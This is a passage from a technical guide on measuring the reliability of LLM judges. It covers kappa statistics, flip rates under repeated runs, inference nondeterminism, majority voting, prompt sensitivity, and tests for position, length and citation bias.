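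Kappa has a related problem when the judge is only one of several fallible raters. In *DyMT-ESB*, the same human labels gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 and a Randolph's kappa of 0.65. Fleiss' kappa, which handles three or more raters, estimates chance agreement from how often people used each label, so chance agreement is high when one label dominates. Randolph's kappa always sets it at one divided by the number of possible labels. Both figures are valid, but without a table of counts, a reader who sees only one could reach the wrong conclusion.

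When scores are ordered, a small disagreement should count for less than a large one. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so on a five-level scale a miss of one level counts a sixteenth as much as a miss of four. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used it to check a judge that scored, on five levels, how well a proposed law matched the structure of the true one. The judge matched the combined label from five experts exactly 66.7% of the time, but its weighted kappa was 0.84, within the experts' own range of 0.74 to 0.90.

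| Situation | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Picking the better of two answers, with no ties and the order shuffled | Raw agreement, with kappa |
| Pass or fail, with labels good enough to treat as the truth | Balanced accuracy or J, with sensitivity and specificity |
| The judge against one fallible person | Cohen's kappa, with the counts |
| Three or more raters | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
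| Ordered scores | Weighted kappa, with exact agreement |

Pooling different kinds of items can inflate any of the kappas. *CheckerBench* reports 92.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.852 across its 600 judgments. Kappas calculated from the counts for its six subsets range from 0.76 to 0.86 and average 0.82. The pooled kappa is higher than most of the subset kappas because some subsets had far more positive labels than others, so a judge got credit for differences between subsets as well as for telling items apart within them.

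### Items with more than one defensible label

All these statistics assume that each item has one right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines items for which one person could reasonably accept two different labels. For example, a comment may be toxic if meant seriously but harmless if it was a joke among friends. Most labelling tasks make the rater choose one label, so they don't record whether the rater would also have accepted the other.

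Suppose 100 people must each pick one label for such a comment, and 30 pick "toxic" and 70 pick "not toxic". If 30% of the second group would also have accepted "toxic", then 30 + 21 = 51 people find that label reasonable. A moderator who removes comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic would remove this one, even though most people picked "not toxic". A judge that answers "not toxic" is scored as correct because it matches the majority, but its answer would lead this moderator to the wrong decision.

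Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters must pick one label, their choices cannot reveal which sets of labels they would accept, unless the instructions cover every case. Adding more raters doesn't solve this. The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and say exactly when to use it. Alternatively, raters can mark every label they find reasonable, and the evaluator can compare the share of raters who accept each label with how often the judge accepts it.

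*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 11 tasks. On toxicity, the usual forced-choice comparison ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When the comparison allowed for multiple acceptable labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. The final conference version of the paper includes a ninth model and puts the largest loss at 31%.

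Those numbers depend on an assumption about how many people would have accepted a second label. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated this using the range they had measured in the models. The reversal on toxicity is therefore possible but has not been measured in human raters, and on one of the language-inference tasks the usual method picked the right judge. In the simulations, collecting both forced choices and acceptable labels for only 100 items worked almost as well as having the acceptable labels for the whole set.

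### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. Their 21 judges, from nine providers, graded 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. They made about 541,000 judgments in total, including repeated runs and tests that swapped the order of the answers. All the judges used the same pairwise prompt and a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random.

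The researchers also switched off the reasoning that newer models do before answering, or cut it to a minimum where they could. This kept the judges comparable and left room for the verdict. But it probably lowered some scores on JudgeBench, where a judge often has to work through a math or coding problem to spot the wrong answer.

Each cell gives raw agreement, kappa and the judge's rank by kappa:

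| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.511 (1st) | 96.4%, 0.841 (2nd) | 95.6%, 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.489 (2nd) | 95.6%, 0.875 (1st) | 94.3%, 0.879 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5%, 0.486 (3rd) | 79.1%, 0.545 (13th) | 92.1%, 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.465 (5th) | 66.4%, 0.283 (20th) | 89.2%, 0.769 (17th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6%, 0.457 (7th) | 81.2%, 0.606 (9th) | 94.0%, 0.879 (5th) |
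| GPT-oss 120B | 83.3%, 0.441 (12th) | 85.4%, 0.687 (6th) | 94.4%, 0.880 (3rd) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8%, 0.430 (17th) | 86.8%, 0.715 (5th) | 92.0%, 0.834 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0%, 0.406 (18th) | 64.5%, 0.289 (19th) | 82.9%, 0.616 (21st) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.8%, 0.376 (21st) | 69.6%, 0.372 (16th) | 90.1%, 0.798 (15th) |
| All 21 judges | 78.8–85.1%, 0.376–0.511 | 64.5–96.4%, 0.271–0.875 | 82.9–95.6%, 0.616–0.898 |

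Eleven of the 21 judges moved four or more places in rank between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved furthest, falling 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose 12. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on every benchmark. The paper's text says Claude Opus 4.6 did too, but its rank table puts Opus fourth on RewardBench.

Many of the changes in rank mean little. The paper gives no margins of error, but with 2,391 comparisons, a kappa on MT-Bench is uncertain by roughly 0.03 either way, which is as large as the gap between Llama in 5th place and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 14th. Llama's low score on JudgeBench is more reliable, because it trails the leaders by more than 0.5. A model can be good at predicting which chat answer people will prefer without being able to find the mistake in a proof.

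### Why the kappas on MT-Bench are so low

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, a gap that Norman and colleagues call "kappa deflation". Correcting for chance agreement of one third would lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 only to about 0.77, but its reported kappa is 0.511. Ties seem to account for the rest of the gap. The paper's appendix confirms that raw agreement leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, and it lists three possible labels for MT-Bench (first answer, second answer and tie), but it doesn't state outright that kappa includes the ties. If it does, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67% on the full set.

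GPT-4's original results on MT-Bench fit this explanation well. Zheng and colleagues measured 66% agreement with ties included, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if the three labels are equally common. That is close to what the leading judges scored in 2026. Without ties, there are only two labels and chance agreement is about one half, so GPT-4's 85% would give a kappa of about 0.70. Correcting for chance therefore takes off about 15 points, and most of the remaining gap comes from switching to a different set of items. The judges are fairly good at picking the answer people preferred but much worse at agreeing with people about when neither is better.

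Norman and colleagues also write that a balanced mix of labels raises chance agreement, but it lowers it.

On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower kappa, which is a smaller puzzle of the same kind. With two labels in a roughly equal mix, that shouldn't happen if both statistics cover the same items. One of them may exclude items where the judge declared a tie or gave no usable verdict. Anyone publishing these statistics should say which items each one includes.

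### Stable judges with a strong position bias

Qwen 3 8B had near-perfect test-retest reliability (0.992), so rerunning it on the same prompts would have revealed almost none of its position bias. That bias was 0.192, meaning that it picked one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of the JudgeBench pairs.

A judge can also have a low bias score and still be inconsistent. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, but its verdict changed on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs, nearly as often as Qwen's. The changes went in both directions, so they cancelled out in the average.

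Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a five-step protocol for testing a judge before using it:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha with any raw agreement figure, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with stored responses turned off so that each run is new.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
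5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These precautions take little effort, and the second and fifth would have caught both Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other stable but biased judge. The limit of 0.10 is generous, though, because it allows a judge to pick one position almost 60% of the time. The protocol also doesn't include collecting labels from the judge's own task or measuring how well people agree on them. Ranks changed so much between three public benchmarks that a good result on two of them is weak evidence about a fourth task.

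### An easier decision

Agreement can be much higher when the judge has less to decide. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 models would help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing results. Each of its 270 scenarios has four versions that ask for improper help and one harmless version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of the 21,600 responses complied or refused, and they gave the same verdict on 96.3% (kappa 0.942). Three people labelled a sample of 1,000 responses. GPT-5.5 matched their majority label on 90.8% of the sample (kappa 0.857) and Claude on 91.5% (kappa 0.868).

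The judges had to recognise whether a response gave the help the user had asked for, and the evidence was usually easy to see. They didn't have to solve a problem or compare two good answers. The prompt defined both labels and listed the areas of research ethics it covered.

The headline kappas are still somewhat inflated. They imply a chance agreement of about 36%, which is too low for two labels but about right for four. The researchers seem to have pooled four labels: "compliance" and "refusal" for the improper requests, and "helpful compliance" and "false refusal" for the harmless ones. A judge can't confuse the two pairs, because each prompt offers only one of them. On the improper requests alone, kappa is about 0.91 between the judges and about 0.77 between GPT-5.5 and the human majority.

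Agreement also varied a lot with the wording of the request:

| Version of the request | Three people (Fleiss' kappa) | The two judges | GPT-5.5 and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 0.618 | 96.3%, 0.875 | 87.5%, 0.616 |
| Overt | 0.898 | 96.9%, 0.937 | 93.0%, 0.858 |
| Covert | 0.657 | 92.4%, 0.846 | 77.7%, 0.545 |
| Most covert | 0.898 | 96.7%, 0.919 | 96.5%, 0.910 |
| Harmless | 0.839 | 99.0%, 0.820 | 99.0%, 0.870 |

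On the harmless requests, the two judges had their highest raw agreement but their lowest kappa, because nearly every response was helpful.

People agreed equally well on the overt and the most covert requests, so how well the misconduct was hidden doesn't explain the other rows. Both ask for a finished product, such as a results table with invented values, and it is easy to see whether the response contains one. The most overt requests often ask whether a plan is acceptable, and the covert ones ask how to present something. A response to either can mix warnings with usable advice, and then the labeller has to decide how much help is too much.

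On the covert requests, the two judges agreed with each other far more than either did with people. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human majority on 22% of these responses and Claude on 23%, but they disagreed with each other on only about 8%. If those rates hold for the same responses, both judges disagreed with the human majority on roughly 19% of them. Checking one judge against the other would therefore have missed most of the disagreements with the human majority, so human labels were needed to find them.

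## Measuring how much verdicts change when the judge is run again

A judge that agrees with the human label in one run may disagree in the next, even if nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the answer. To find out how often this happens, a developer can run the judge several times on each item and calculate the flip rate:

flip rate = 1 − (runs that give the most common verdict) / (all runs)

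If 43 of 50 runs prefer answer A, the flip rate is 14%. The flip rate cannot exceed 50% when there are two possible verdicts, but it can when the judge may also declare a tie.

### Why the same input gives different verdicts

Much of the variation comes from a setting called temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature T controls how the logits z of the possible next tokens become probabilities:

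p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Suppose a judge at a temperature of 1 has a 60% chance of writing A as its verdict and a 40% chance of writing B. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises A's chance to 69%. At 0, the judge always writes A, the more likely token. A judge that explains itself before giving a verdict has many more chances to vary, because a different word early in the explanation can lead to a different conclusion.

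Models usually don't give the same text every time at temperature 0, although in theory they should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

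The article traces the difference to the way servers share their work:

1. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.
2. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
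3. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and shifts the logits slightly.
4. If two tokens were almost equally likely, the shift can put the other one ahead. Every later token then follows from a different text.

An identical batch would give identical results, so the chip isn't behaving randomly. But users can't control which other requests are in their batch. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation.

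Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens' logits have to be for batching to change which token a model ranks first. They ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared 32,640 predictions of the next token. The top choice changed in 62 of them, all among the 4.3% where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Changes were more common with less precise number formats. In a second test, there were none with 32-bit numbers, 45 with one 16-bit format and 320 with a less precise one.

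Such changes are rare per token, but a longer text is more likely to contain one. When the researchers generated solutions to school maths problems at both batch sizes, 53.8% differed somewhere. Most such differences are probably harmless changes of wording. They matter more for judges that reason at length, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that early rounding differences can lead a reasoning model to a different line of reasoning. The number and type of chips also affect the output.

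Developers who run their own judge can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26.

### Fifty runs on the same pairs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of answers, running each comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1. Each pair had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Both answers were usually good, which made this a hard test. The judges could also call a tie.

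The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few questions were close to that average. In the per-question results, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 14, although the paper's summary table lists 8 and 10. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions (28% of the total). The highest flip rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, a tie, occurred in 44% of runs.

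The two judges were mostly unstable on different questions. At least one judge exceeded 20% on 14 questions, but both did on only two of those. A developer who switches to another judge will therefore need to find the unstable questions again.

Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the flip rate mixes order effects with chance. A judge that always picked the first answer it saw would not be random at all, but with the order shuffled it would choose each answer in about half the runs, for a flip rate near 50%. The 13.6% is therefore an upper limit on the variation from chance alone, and the paper doesn't break it down by order.

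Ten further runs at temperature 0 suggest that answer order played a part. The mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one question still had a rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the server. If the order changed in these runs too, a judge that favoured one position on that question would produce the same result. An evaluator can separate the two causes by repeating each order several times and calculating a flip rate for each.

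### Newer judges at temperature zero

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) kept the order of the answers fixed, which gives a cleaner measurement of how much verdicts change between runs. Four judges at temperature 0 compared answers from ten models with answers from an old version of GPT-4, and repeated every comparison ten times. The prompts came from Arena-Hard and from AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions.

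Ayyagari's "flip rate" is the chance that two runs disagree. For an item with two possible verdicts and a flip rate of f, as defined above, that chance is 2f(1 − f). A flip rate of 14% thus means that two runs disagree 24% of the time. The table shows how often two runs disagreed:

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
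| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Again, all the disagreement between runs came from a minority of items. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 25%. Gemini's flip rate over the whole set was therefore about 3%.

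These rates may be too low, because the cloud service could sometimes have returned a stored response instead of running the judge again. All four judges also ran on one company's platform, so some of the differences between them may come from how the platform serves each model.

Other tests of recent models give similar figures. Norman and colleagues report how often a single run matched the majority verdict, and subtracting that from one gives the flip rate. On MT-Bench, the flip rate was 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. On JudgeBench, it was 1.1% and 1.4% for the same two models, but 8.1% for GLM-5. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports flip rates of 2–9% for frontier judges when the evaluator repeats a prompt at temperature 0 or adds a random string to it.

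### How many runs a majority vote needs

The usual remedy is to run the judge an odd number of times and take the majority verdict. If the runs are independent and there are two possible verdicts, the chance that n runs recover the judge's usual verdict is:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) (1 − f)^k f^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of runs that give the usual verdict, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k runs from n. With a flip rate of 14% and three runs, the chance is 0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 0.947. Other flip rates give very different results:

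| Flip rate | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | Runs needed for about 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 86% | 95% | 98% | 99.8% | 3 |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% | 7 |
| 30% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 15 |
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 65 |
| 45% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% | about 270 |

For unstable items, the last column is approximately 2.7 × f(1 − f) / (0.5 − f)², where f is the flip rate. This value rises steeply as f approaches 50%, because the denominator approaches zero.

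Yagubyan found that 11 runs were needed on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, although an item with the average flip rate needs only three. The numbers differ because some items flip much more often than others. For example, if 66% of items never flip and the other 34% have a flip rate of 40%, the mean is still 13.6%, but three runs recover only 88% of the usual verdicts, and reaching 95% takes 27 runs. Even 50 runs are an unreliable reference for the items that flip most. If an item's true flip rate is 46%, the majority of 50 runs matches its usual verdict only about 70% of the time.

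It is therefore wasteful to give every item the same number of runs. A better plan is to run everything three times, accept the items on which all three runs agree, and spend the remaining budget on the others. Take 1,000 items, of which 700 have a flip rate of 2% and 300 have a flip rate of 30%:

| Plan | Calls to the judge | Items that don't get the usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One run each | 1,000 | 104 |
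| Three runs each | 3,000 | 66 |
| Three runs each, then 12 more if they disagree | about 5,800 | 20 |
| Fifteen runs each | 15,000 | 15 |

The third plan gets most of the benefit of the fourth for well under half the cost. It misses a few items because an unstable judge sometimes gives the same unusual verdict three times in a row. Items that are still split after 15 runs are probably not worth running another 50 times, because the judge has almost no preference. Recording a tie or sending the item to a person is more informative.

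### Errors that survive every vote

Voting returns the verdict that the judge usually gives, whether or not it is right. If a judge picks the worse answer in 80% of its runs, a single run is right 20% of the time, a vote of three 10%, and a vote of 11 1%. Voting changes nothing if the judge picks the worse answer every time, as a judge with a strong position bias may do when the order of the answers stays fixed. Votes from different models can help only where those models make different mistakes.

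Averaging has the same limit when the judge gives scores. Suppose its scores are too high or too low by b on average and vary from run to run with a standard deviation of s. The typical error of an average of k scores is:

√(b² + s²/k)

With b = 80 points and s = 30, a single score has a typical error of 85 points, and the average of ten scores has a typical error of 81.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score student essays in Portuguese and 11 of them score essays in English. They scored each essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. A single score or the average of two was enough to reach 0.80 on a measure of consistency that runs from 0 to 1. Most of the variation between repeats came from the temperature setting. Even with repeats, the judges were less accurate than a second trained human on the Portuguese essays and on three of the four English sets. On the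 Portuguese exam's 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average.

### Summarising repeated scores

Flip rates don't suit numerical scores very well, because a change from 8 to 9 counts as much as a change from 2 to 9. The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) instead compares the variation between answers with the variation between repeated scores of the same answer. In its simplest form:

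ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between repeats)

An ICC of 1 means that repeated scores never differ. An ICC of 0 means that all the variation is noise.

Yagubyan's judges also scored every answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The average gaps between the paired answers were 0.19 and 0.36 points, far too small to detect from one score per answer.

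The ICCs are also low because nearly all the chosen answers scored around 9. The reported shares of variance imply that true scores had a standard deviation of about 0.67. If the set had included enough bad answers to raise that to 2, the same noise would have given an ICC of about 0.92.

### Small changes to the prompt

A judge that gives the same verdict on every run may still change it when someone rewords the prompt. Yagubyan tested a second prompt on ten questions, with 20 runs per question for each judge. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

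Some of those changes may have been chance. If the flip rate is 40%, the majority of 20 runs gives the judge's less common verdict about one time in eight. The experiment didn't rerun the original prompt for comparison. The second prompt also told the judge to think step by step, so the two prompts differed in more than wording.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes to the prompts in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They used four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos in five important words, one with three extra line breaks and one with synonyms for five words. Seven judges graded text or images at temperature 0.

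The researchers analysed the grades with item response theory, a set of statistical models that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the answer takes the place of the student, and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question:

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

θ is the quality of the answer as the judge perceives it, and all four versions share it. β_k is the quality at which a grade of k or higher becomes more likely than not. α says how sharply the grades respond to quality. For example, if θ = 1, β_4 = 0.5 and α = 2, the answer has a 73% chance of getting a 4 or better. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β values, so the model can tell a change in how the judge uses the scale from a difference between answers.

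Choi and colleagues then calculate two measures of consistency:

- **Prompt consistency (C_V)** starts by grouping the answers by grade and measuring how much θ varies within each group. C_V is the standard deviation of this figure across the four prompts, divided by its mean. Lower is better, and the threshold is 0.10.
- **Marginal reliability (ρ)** is the variance of the estimated θ values divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. Higher is better, and the threshold is 0.70.

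A judge can meet one threshold and miss the other. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the relevance of summaries, ρ was high at 0.91, but C_V was 0.25, which suggests the judge was sensitive to the prompt. The pattern reversed when it graded factual consistency, with a C_V of 0.07 and a ρ of 0.55.

No judge met both thresholds on all 20 criteria. GPT-4o met both on six, and Qwen3-30B on none. Verdicts on images were the most sensitive to the prompt, with C_V between 0.16 and 1.32.

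More detailed instructions often improved prompt consistency. When GPT-4o judged the naturalness of a chat reply, they lowered its C_V from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking it to reason first lowered C_V to 0.01. Choi and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings further improvement, but adding it to the detailed prompt raised C_V on all five criteria for both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B.

C_V would also barely change if a rewording raised every grade by one point, because the same answers would still be grouped together. But a developer with a fixed pass mark would see many more answers pass, so the average grade and the share of changed verdicts are worth checking as well.

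### When the coefficient describes the answers

The effect of the chosen answers on the ICC is part of a wider problem. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates it with the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, **KR-20**. Exam designers use KR-20 to check whether the questions on a test rank students consistently. With a judge, the checklist items take the place of the questions:

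KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

K is the number of checklist items, p_j is the share of answers that pass item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 is high when answers that pass one item tend to pass the others too. It requires only one run and no human labels, so it is tempting to use as a quick test of a judge.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist. Because Zhu chose which facts went into each answer, the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them. Its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223, and the correct verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5231, so a perfect judge would have appeared about as unreliable by this measure.

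That near-tie was partly luck. Haiku got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, and KR-20 would have averaged 0.47 if those errors had been scattered at random. But several errors often fell on the same answer, which raised the coefficient.

A simulation shows more clearly how much KR-20 depends on the answers being judged. Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when all answers had the same expected quality, to 0.68, when they ran from very poor to very good. A judge with a 20% error rate could even get about the same KR-20 (0.457) as one with a 10% error rate (0.451) if it judged a more varied set of answers.

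Choi and colleagues treat a ρ below 0.70 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unfit to judge. Zhu makes a similar objection to this, because ρ also depends on how much the answers differ. Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. When judges marked chat replies as understandable or not, ρ was between 0.34 and 0.53 for all seven judges, including those that did well on other criteria. The replies or the yes-or-no scale are a more likely cause than seven bad judges. However, Choi and colleagues did vary the prompt, so their method reveals something about the judge that KR-20 can't.

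Flip rates also depend on the items. In Ayyagari's study, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed almost twice as often on AlpacaEval 2 as on Arena-Hard, although it was judging the same ten models. In a pilot on part of Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 comparing two Gemini models with each other disagreed 2.9% of the time, more than 20 times its rate in the main test. The pairs, prompt and output format all differed from the main test, so it is unclear which change caused the gap. A flip rate measured on someone else's benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on a new task.

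Zhu recommends reporting any such coefficient next to its value for the correct verdicts, along with the spread of the answers' true scores. The judge's error rates are even more useful. For example, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so a developer can see that it is too lenient.

To measure sensitivity to wording, Zhu proposes grading the same answers with several paraphrased prompts and estimating how much of the variance in grades comes from the wording. Rerunning a single prompt can't measure this, because a judge that always gives the same answer to that prompt would get a perfect score even if rewording the prompt changed its verdicts. Zhu tested the method only in simulation, where three paraphrases gave very imprecise estimates, so a test on a real judge should use more.

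### What repeat noise does to a ranking

Unstable verdicts on single items may have little effect on a benchmark's overall results. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) checked this for a benchmark that ranks 39 models on German public-sector tasks, such as summarising documents. GPT-4o mini judges part of each task. The researchers set its temperature to 0, fixed its random seed and ran it ten times on samples of 200 items. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

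That is small compared with the gap between a good model and a bad one, but large compared with the gap between neighbours in the ranking. The summarisation scores run from 0.46 to 0.78, so neighbouring models are on average 0.32/38 ≈ 0.008 apart. For question answering, the average gap is about 0.006. Rerunning the judge could therefore change the order of neighbouring models, although the parts of each score that don't use a judge reduce the effect.

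The limited number of test items adds to the uncertainty. In question answering, only two of the 38 neighbouring pairs had intervals that didn't overlap, and 16 models, including the leader, were statistically tied for first. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the results as broad tiers. Switching judge models changed the scores of individual items two to four times as much as rerunning the same judge.

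Ayyagari found a similar pattern. Across ten runs, every judge kept the same model in first place, and no model went from beating the GPT-4 baseline to losing to it. The middle of the ranking was less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed the order of two Llama models in four of its ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its top three on Arena-Hard in more than half of the comparisons between runs.

With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs of models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate. When Ayyagari removed the run-to-run noise from the calculation, six were still too close. The main obstacle was that the benchmark had only 500 prompts.

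A formula shows why more runs help so little here. If a benchmark scores N answers R times each, the variance of the average score is:

(variance between answers + variance between repeats / R) / N

Scoring more answers reduces the error from both sources of variation, while repeating the judge on the same answers reduces only the error from variation between runs. In Yagubyan's scores, the variance is about 0.44 between answers and 0.36 between repeats. With those variances and 1,000 calls, the standard error of the average score is 0.069 if the judge scores 100 answers ten times each, and 0.028 if it scores 1,000 answers once each. If only the average matters and more test items are available, it is better to use the calls on new items. Repeats are worthwhile when someone will act on an individual verdict, for example to pass or fail a student's essay.

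## Testing the judge for bias

A tester can check a judge for bias by changing one feature that should not matter, keeping the content the same, and counting how often the verdict changes. Rerunning the judge on the same input cannot reveal a bias that appears in every run. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers, and the tester then adds an invented citation to the worse one. If the judge now picks the worse answer, either the citation changed the verdict or the verdict changed by chance.

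Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, introduced CALM, an early test suite that covers 12 biases and separates bias from random inconsistency. They measured how often six judges kept their verdicts after a change, and how often they kept them when the same comparison was run again unchanged. On pairs drawn from human preference data, GPT-4-Turbo repeated its verdict 85.6% of the time. With a fake citation in one answer, it kept its verdict 84.6% of the time, so the citation had almost no measurable effect. Without the unchanged repeats, the citation would seem to have changed 15% of the verdicts. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred one of the answers, GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict 63.8% of the time. Those judges are now old, but the method still works.

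### How to build each test

| Feature | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap two answers, or put one identical answer in both places | The text of the answers |
| Length | Pad one answer with extra words | The facts and the reasoning |
| Formatting | Turn plain prose into headings, bullet points and bold text | The wording, as far as possible |
| Cited authority | Add an invented source to the worse answer | The claim that it supports |
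| Confident tone | Remove phrases such as "I think" from a wrong answer | The claim itself |
| Majority opinion | Tell the judge that 90% of people prefer the worse answer | Both answers |
| The judge's own family | Replace the judge's answer with one from an unrelated model | Whether the answer is right |

The tests for citations, tone and majority opinion work best on pairs where one answer is known to be better. The change should favour the worse answer, because a citation can't make the judge switch to an answer it already prefers. In CALM, citing invented books or quotations affected verdicts more than citing invented web addresses.

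A model asked to pad an answer may shorten it instead. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers, and 16 came out shorter than the originals. An earlier version of the analysis classified answers by their position in the prompt instead of their measured length, which inflated the verbosity results. Evaluators should also check that the padding adds nothing useful, since a longer explanation can be a better one.

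It is hard to change how confident an answer sounds without changing what it claims. "The rash is probably an allergy" and "The rash is an allergy" make different claims, and a judge may have good reason to prefer one of them. A safer test uses questions with a definite answer and makes only the wrong answer more confident. Tripathi and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote losing answers to sound more assertive. CALM tested emotional tone instead. Its judges kept their verdicts in 65–80% of cases after an emotional rewrite, compared with at least 97% when they judged the same answers again. They mostly marked emotional answers down, especially fearful ones.

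The same method works on the judging prompt. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges score answers from 1 to 5, then reordered the descriptions of the five scores. This changed 19–46% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset, usually by one point. For GPT-4o, the range was 19–28%. These figures include any changes that rerunning the same prompt would have caused. Adding an example answer worth 5 points changed 35–49% of the scores, and the researchers count this as bias too. But the example gives the judge information about what a good response contains, so some of those changes may be improvements.

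### A score that shows the direction

Counting changed verdicts doesn't show which way they moved. Soumik uses a signed bias score:

b = P(prefers the target) − P(prefers the other)

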